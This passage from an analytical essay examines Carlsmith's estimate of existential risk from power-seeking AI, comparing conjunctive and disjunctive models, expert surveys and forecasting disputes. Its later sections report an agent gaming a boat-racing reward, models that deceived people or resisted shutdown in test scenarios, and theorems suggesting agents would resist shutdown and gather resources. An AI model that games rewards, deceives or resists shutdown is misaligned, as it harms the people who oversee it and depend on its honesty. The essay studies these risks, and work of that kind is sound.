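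Much of the dispute about those futures concerns whether people can recover from mistakes. Carlsmith expects developers to use AI systems in limited settings, find problems and withdraw systems that misbehave. He thinks it may be misleading to imagine a "big red deploy button" that somebody presses with almost no idea what will happen. He also points to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters than those under discussion. If he is right, people could still recover after one safeguard fails. Soares thinks there will be few useful warnings, in which case people might not recover from the first serious failure.

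#### The argument about the 80%

The figure for incentives came up again in 2025, when a critic on LessWrong wrote that Carlsmith's estimate involved only an 80% chance that "anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another user pointed out that the 80% was for *strong incentives* to build *APS systems*, a much narrower claim. Somebody could try without a strong incentive, and many AI agents might not meet the definition of an APS system. The critic accepted the correction.

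The user who defended Carlsmith on this point still thought his report suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy, and would have given the premise 90% or perhaps 95%. This user's doubt was that some other design might be more competitive by the time APS systems become possible. A third user thought even 90% was too low and offered to bet on it, suggesting that annual spending of more than $1 billion would count as a strong incentive.

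The premise has only a small effect on the total. Raising its probability from 80% to 95% increases Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 6.1%, and raising it to 100% would give 6.4%. The fallacy could explain a much larger error only if the probabilities of several other premises were also too low.

#### No direct reply to the simulations

Carlsmith doesn't seem to have replied publicly to Bates or to the other simulations of his argument. His closest comment on their method came in his exchange with Soares, where he said he generally dislikes assigning subjective probabilities to subjective probabilities, such as being 50% sure that his probability for something is above 80%. He suggested that a clearer alternative is to estimate the chance that a certain amount of further thought would raise his probability above 80%.

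Under that definition, a spread around Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty would describe where his estimate might end up after more thought. The disagreement among 42 survey respondents, or among a dozen reviewers, is at best a rough guide to that.

### Bates asks for a rival model

Readers of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* also objected that Carlsmith's model was unusually conjunctive, and pointed Bates to arguments for disjunctive risk by Soares and others. Bates called these strong philosophical arguments but said they weren't models. Soares had implied that he had a model, but hadn't published it. Bates found it strange that people who study AI risk feel so little pressure to draw the structure of their models, even on paper. He suggested that some were cagey, implying that their real model was too complicated to fit in a post.

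This is a fair request, because publishing a model lets others test it and check whether its steps are independent. But critics can show that a method is biased without offering a complete alternative. Bates also tried four steps instead of six, which barely changed his 1.6% result. This doesn't resolve their objection, because catastrophe in the shorter model still requires every step.

One reader argued that including a broader range of models would raise the estimate substantially, so presenting 1.6% as the best estimate was misleading. Bates agreed that the risk of *something* bad happening because of AI was substantially higher than 1.6%, but he was less sure about the Future Fund's narrower question on loss of control. He thought a disjunctive model might include more opportunities for people to misuse AI deliberately, which could even lower the share of the risk that comes from loss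 of control.

Bates also disliked having to choose between the labels "conjunctive" and "disjunctive". He said a good model multiplies or adds probabilities as each step requires. He expected his main finding, that low-risk worlds are more common than high-risk ones, to hold for a mixed model as long as some conjunctive steps remained and people were uncertain enough about them.

### Reversing the model

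Suppose survival requires that two independent safeguards both work, for example a reliable test for dangerous AI systems and an agreement that every developer will use it. Each safeguard's chance of working is either 10% or 90%, and these two values are equally likely.

| First safeguard works | Second safeguard works | Chance of survival | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 99% |
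| 10% | 90% | 9% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 19% |

With a single estimate of 50% for each safeguard, the risk would be 75%. Adding the spread leaves the mean at 75% but raises the median to 91% and the geometric mean of odds to 87.5%. With six safeguards of this kind, the mean is 98.4% and the median is 99.9%.

To an analyst who reported the median, uncertainty would make AI look safer under Carlsmith's structure but more dangerous under an alternative structure. The Analytica modellers called this paradox an illusion because the mean stays the same.

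#### Why rewording the premises isn't enough

Stating the premises negatively doesn't reverse the effect, with or without a spread around the numbers, although the modellers' explanation could suggest that it does. In the earlier example, catastrophe needs two premises to hold, each either 10% or 90% likely. In the reworded model, each premise has a 90% or 10% chance of *failing*, and humanity survives if at least one fails. The four possible risks are unchanged, so the mean is still 25% and the median 9%.

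Carlsmith's appendix includes versions like this, phrased in terms of things going well. They give about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, as they must if his numbers are consistent. He meant them to counter the feeling that doubting a claim is more respectable than accepting it, whatever the claim is. Soares pointed out that these versions didn't address his own objection, since humanity still needed only one premise to fail. Answering 50% to each of six such questions gives a 63 in 64 chance of survival.

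The median rises only if the model describes different events, so that survival requires every safeguard to work. The choice between the two structures depends on whether humanity survives if any one premise fails, or only if every safeguard works.

#### Mixed models

A small example shows when Bates's expectation about mixed models holds. Take three independent conditions, A, B and C, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%:

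| Catastrophe happens if | Mean risk | Median risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds, and so does at least one of B and C | 37.5% | 13.5% |
| A holds, or B and C both do | 62.5% | 86.5% |

In the first row, low risks are typical even though there are two routes through the second stage. This supports Bates, because every route has to pass through A. In the second row, A is enough by itself, and high risks become typical. Both models contain one "and" and one "or", so a few conjunctive steps don't guarantee his result, which depends on where those steps come in the model.

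The first row resembles Carlsmith's argument if you add alternative routes to some of his premises. Catastrophe from APS systems can't happen unless somebody can build them. The second row is closer to a world with many developers, where either one reckless developer or several smaller failures occurring together can cause a catastrophe.

### Averaging over structures

The Analytica modellers thought people should be uncertain about the structure as well as the probabilities. They doubted that everything on a list must go right for humanity to survive, because it has got through earlier dangers without a clear path to lasting safety. They also saw why Soares considers AI different, given how many developers there are and how much damage any one might do. Participants in their workshop thought Carlsmith's model leaned towards optimism, but didn't want to replace it with one that leaned as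 far towards pessimism.

The modellers built only Carlsmith's version, but they suggested comparing it with a model in which success requires technical alignment, good decisions about deployment, and coordination. One can combine two such models using the law of total probability, weighting each model's risk by the chance that its structure is right.

Using Carlsmith's 5% and the 77.5% from Soares's example gives these results:

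| Weight on the conjunctive model | Combined risk |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 5% |
| 95% | 8.6% |
| 80% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 41% |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from one model to the other changes the estimated risk by about seven percentage points, which is more than Carlsmith's estimate itself. An analyst who uses only the six premises in effect gives the other model no weight, and widening the distributions around the six probabilities cannot correct for that.

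The figures in the table are only illustrations, since the two models don't estimate quite the same thing. Carlsmith's covers one kind of AI catastrophe, while Soares's example is about whether humanity survives to 2070. A proper comparison would need the same outcome and deadline in both. People would also have to assume each model's structure is right when answering its questions. If someone gives Carlsmith's premise on enormous harm 90% because a single reckless developer could cause it, their answer already includes part of the disjunctive view, and adding a second model would count that part twice.

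A simulation can include both structures by choosing one at random in each round, according to its weight, before drawing the probabilities. If the conjunctive example with two premises and the disjunctive one with two safeguards get equal weights, the combined mean and median are both 50%. With 80% of the weight on the conjunctive model, the mean is 35%, up from 25% for that model alone, but the median is still 9%, so an analyst who reported only the median would miss the effect of a 20% chance that the conjunctive structure is wrong.

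## How much weight can the inputs bear?

The distributions in these re-analyses consist of probabilities that people gave when asked. They are evidence about AI only to the extent that those people knew about it, and different groups of knowledgeable people give very different answers.

### Who answered

Of Bates's 42 respondents, 37 let him publish their data. Among these, 62% came through the blog Astral Codex Ten, 22% through the Effective Altruism Forum and 16% through LessWrong. They had followed AI risk for a median of five years. Eleven called themselves experts, including seven who claimed only marginal expertise.

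In May 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed a more specialised group, sending two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations such as OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. 44 replied. The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and answers across both questions ranged from 1.9% to 98%.

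A reader of Bates's essay pointed out that all 44 had given answers above 1.6%, and guessed that who is asked matters more than how an analyst uses their numbers. Bates replied that almost everyone in his own survey had also put the risk above 1.6%, and compared them to the researchers who had overlooked the role of uncertainty in the Fermi paradox. He could be right that they all made the same mistake, but then it is odd that he called 1.6% the community's "current best guess".

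Bensinger's figures aren't directly comparable with Bates's. His questions had no deadline, and some respondents included futures that are good but far from the best possible in their estimates. One person who answered 50% to the second question said a narrower reading would lower their answer to about 15%. The sample may also overrepresent people with high estimates, as a commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the post that reported the survey, suspected. But fewer respondents gave high estimates than Bensinger had predicted. He expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations to give more than 10% to a claim close to his first question, and 58% of the comparable group in the survey did.

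Surveys of AI researchers in general cover a wider group, but they have their own selection problems. In one by AI Impacts, a group that polls the field regularly, half the respondents put the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought they assumed an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that it hides the topic in the invitation, pays respondents and sends many reminders. These steps should reduce bias in who opens the survey, but they can't stop someone like Dietterich from leaving after reading the questions. AI Impacts also found that seemingly unimportant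 differences in wording change the answers.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, without asking for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarises the result as "Our survey suggests not". This is compatible with the AI Impacts figure, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about harms that seem nearly certain.

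*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Carlsmith's claim that capable systems would seek power. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. A single survey can't separate these explanations, so an analyst can't use this one to decide whether to give more weight to specialists or to outsiders.

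### A disagreement that survives discussion

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether people disagree about AI risk mainly because they haven't heard each other's reasons, in which case a long discussion should bring them together. Their study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, had 22 participants: eleven sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and eleven concerned domain experts. The organisers found the experts through Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project.

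The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, but their estimates had barely moved:

| Median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
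| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said that even these small changes had nothing to do with the discussion.

Both groups expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

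The medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes that included a large fall in population or well-being. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, which matters a great deal for a forecast that ends in 2070.

The organisers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group that tests AI models, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the organisers expected one of their top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

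Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting. Such a sceptic may give low answers to several of Carlsmith's premises for one underlying reason. Shuffling the answers breaks the connection between them.

A commenter on the project thought that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records was a very strong sign that the argument is weak. Carlsmith takes a milder view in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He counts the superforecasters' low numbers as evidence against the argument, along with the fact that markets and academic economists don't seem to expect explosive growth from AI. He also suggests that good forecasters' greatest advantage may be in how they weigh considerations, which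 is hard to argue about. If so, their written reasons could be unconvincing even when their numbers are good.

When two groups disagree this much, the pooled result depends mostly on how many people come from each. The next table assumes that every panellist gives the final median of their own group.

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two concerned people for each sceptic | 13.4% | 4.0% |
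| Equal numbers | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Two sceptics for each concerned person | 6.7% | 0.7% |

An organiser could get any of these results by inviting a few different people, without anyone learning anything new about AI. Bates's 1.6% and the Analytica model's 1% also depend on who was recruited. Running more Monte Carlo draws from the same answers reduces only the sampling noise.

### Can anyone justify such a number?

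The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no current estimate of existential risk from AI is good enough to guide public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate your chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to an AI takeover has ever happened. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones and estimate how big an impact would be catastrophic. AI risk depends on future technology and government, and nobody has such a model for those. That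 leaves personal judgement, or in their words "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a track record, which is why people trust weather forecasters, is almost no evidence of how well someone estimates very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the exact probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure which of them is better using a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

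They use this to warn that forecasters may be exaggerating the risk without anyone noticing. It is also a problem for the re-analyses that report low figures, because a few very low answers strongly influence those figures. No realistic track record could show whether someone's 0.1% for a premise should have been 1%, but the change would multiply the product of that person's six probabilities by ten.

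The inputs to Carlsmith's argument are personal judgements, although the argument looks a little like a calculation from theory because the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. Putting a distribution around the inputs doesn't give them a better basis. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their objection applies equally to 1.6%, 5% and 77%.

#### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to public policy. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and think they may help companies and other private decision makers, which would presumably include a funder like Open Philanthropy. But a government has to justify its restrictions to people who reasonably disagree. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development,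 which they think would probably increase the risk.

A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that governments should also check that their policies make sense if the risk is high.

I think the reader is right, because a decision implies an assumption about the risk even if nobody writes down a number. The safety programme in the urn example halved the risk but gave up 3% of everything at stake, so it is worth adopting only if the risk is above 6%. A government that weighs the gains against the losses and turns it down is acting as if the risk is lower than that. Critics can see and dispute that assumption only if the estimate is explicit. Because Carlsmith gave six numbers, Garfinkel could say that he disagreed mainly about alignment difficulty, and by how much.

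Another reader of the AI as Normal Technology essay raised a problem that more careful forecasting wouldn't solve. For an asteroid, you can estimate the risk if nobody acts, then work out how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. Carlsmith's later premises therefore include a guess about how hard people will try to prevent a disaster. A funder also needs to know how much extra money would change the probability of disaster, and neither the product of his six probabilities nor the simulations estimate that.

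Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on well-designed tests or effects on jobs, because people can check these forecasts and learn which forecasters to trust. Carlsmith's first two premises are close to forecasts of this kind, and five years of progress is enough to start checking them.

### The first two premises since 2021

By late 2026, the first premise looks mostly or entirely true. Companies sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and the best systems rival or beat leading specialists at some kinds of research and programming. Carlsmith's definition requires AI to outperform people only at some set of powerful tasks.

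His third condition, strategic awareness, is harder to check. Today's models can discuss what an AI system would gain from money, computing power or avoiding shutdown, but it is less clear how well they use this knowledge in their own plans. Aschenbrenner thought in 2021 that most of the difficulty lay in strategic awareness, and that such long-range planning would be much harder to build than a human-level language model.

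Thorstad still lists feasibility among the premises a critic could dispute, but he takes the question to be whether anyone can build systems "powerful enough to disempower humanity" by 2070. That is a stricter test than Carlsmith's, and no existing system has passed it. A system could meet Carlsmith's first premise and still be far too weak to take over, because the fifth premise covers whether a takeover succeeds.

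The second premise is easier to judge. A LessWrong user suggested that spending more than $1 billion a year on such systems would show a strong incentive to build them, and AI companies now spend many times that on agents.

Reviewers who have returned to the subject have mostly written about timing. Aschenbrenner, who gave APS systems only a 25% chance by 2070, argued in 2024 that AGI was plausible by 2027. Kokotajlo already had a median date of 2030 when he reviewed the report. His group, the AI Futures Project, now expects AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years, according to its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. None of the reviewers seems to have published a new set of estimates for the six premises.

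#### Setting both premises to 100%

The simplest update is to treat the first two premises as certain and keep the other four answers unchanged. This divides each person's product by their original probability that both premises are true, so the product rises by the largest factor for the people who doubted those premises most.

| | Original product | First two premises at 100% | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
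| Wallace, without premise six | 1.7% | 21% | 12.5 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5 times |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.2 times |
| Nanda | 9% | 28% | 3.1 times |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% | 1.9 times |
| Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.4 times |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 63% | 1.4 times |

The largest single reason Wallace's 2% looked sceptical was the 10% probability he gave to anyone being able to build APS systems by 2070. His 30% for alignment difficulty accounts for most of the doubt that remains. Aschenbrenner's result was a tenth of Carlsmith's and is now about a quarter. The gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters widens instead, with his product going from about 25 times theirs to about 34 times, because they had already given the first two premises high probabilities.

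For the nine reviewers who gave exact figures for all six premises, multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities together gives a mean that also rises, from 11.2% to 20.3%, and a median that rises from 3.5% to 8%. With answers shuffled between reviewers before multiplying, the mean rises from 5.6% to 13.4%. A simulation based on the reviewers' 2021 answers therefore includes a lot of uncertainty that events have since removed.

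Setting the incentives premise to 100% raises the product of the average answers in Bates's survey only from 18.7% to 19.2%. The change is small because Bates had told respondents to assume that somebody invents AGI, and their average answer on incentives was already 97.2%.

#### Why the other answers may not stay the same

The reviewers probably wouldn't leave the last four answers unchanged, although doing so is convenient. Each of those answers was conditional on APS systems arriving *by 2070*, so it averages over arrival dates from the 2020s to the 2060s.

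Suppose someone in 2021 thought the risk from APS systems was 20% if they arrived early and 5% if they arrived late, and that a late arrival was four times as likely. Their estimate of the risk, conditional on the systems arriving at all, would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5%, or 8%. If the systems then arrived early, that estimate should rise to 20%. Multiplying by the old 8% would miss most of the increase in risk.

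In his review, Aschenbrenner expected the truly dangerous systems to come well after other very capable AI, by which time people would have "a lot more experience and tools". He called this an important part of his optimism about alignment. He also expected those other systems to help with defence. If planning systems arrive at about the same time as the tools meant to defend against them, his 20% for disempowerment has less support, and 2.6% is probably too low for someone who still accepts the rest of his reasoning.

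Wallace's reason for giving alignment difficulty only 30% has also weakened. He suspected that nobody could build APS systems without learning a great deal about how AI goals work, and doubted that developers would teach goals through anything as crude as training data. But today's agents are trained on enormous amounts of data, and researchers still understand little of what happens inside them.

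An early arrival also leaves more than 40 years before 2070 for something to go wrong. But gradual progress could lower the estimates for the later premises, because developers can practise on weaker agents and people may respond to small failures before large ones are possible. The concerned participants in the eight-week project said they would worry less if evaluators had found no AI able to copy itself or avoid shutdown by 2030, because AI would have improved for years without showing those dangers. So 9.9% is only the result of changing two of Carlsmith's inputs. Its closeness to the "greater than 10%" he now gives means little, since his worry had grown especially about premises two to five.

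### Evidence on the later premises

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the case for misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive". It found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. In one example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to circle and crash repeatedly to collect points instead of finishing the race. In another, an AI system used in health care predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. It rated Black patients as less sick than they were, because unequal access to care meant less money was spent on them.

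Such failures support the idea that developers can't fully control what a system learns to pursue, but neither system was seeking power. The review found no public example of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned goals. It predates today's agents, and researchers have since reported models that deceived people or resisted shutdown in artificial test scenarios. Those results make it harder to justify a probability near zero for premise three. They are weaker evidence for premise four, which requires enormous damage outside a test.

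The 2023 review relied partly on mathematical proofs to argue that some future systems would seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known of these, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states of the world and receives a reward in each. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, while other choices let it reach more states.

If an agent can end up in four final states, one of which is shutdown, and we assign them four different rewards in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the orders. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version of this, that for most ways of rearranging the rewards, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer. They suggest that capable agents would therefore tend to resist shutdown, and conjecture that such agents would gather resources at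 the expense of others.

Thorstad has three objections:

- **The theorem is about the wrong claim.** An agent that avoids shutdown doesn't necessarily want to disempower humanity. Keeping options open might even favour leaving people in charge of their lives, since a world without them offers fewer agents to interact with.
- **The problem might be easy to fix.** Replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland now has the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there and stay. If a sophisticated agent would see through this trick, then counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.
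- **Rearranged rewards don't move anyone.** An agent acts on the rewards it has, not on the ones it would have if somebody shuffled them. To predict its behaviour, you need to know which goals training is likely to produce.

The last objection seems to me to matter most for Carlsmith's argument. Developers don't pick goals at random, so the share of possible goals that favour power can't be used as the probability of premise three or four. Anyone who raised those probabilities because of the theorem should lower them again. But training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals, as the boat race shows, and the theorem's failure doesn't make power-seeking unlikely. Better estimates would have to come from studying what training does to capable agents, not from asking more people for their probabilities.
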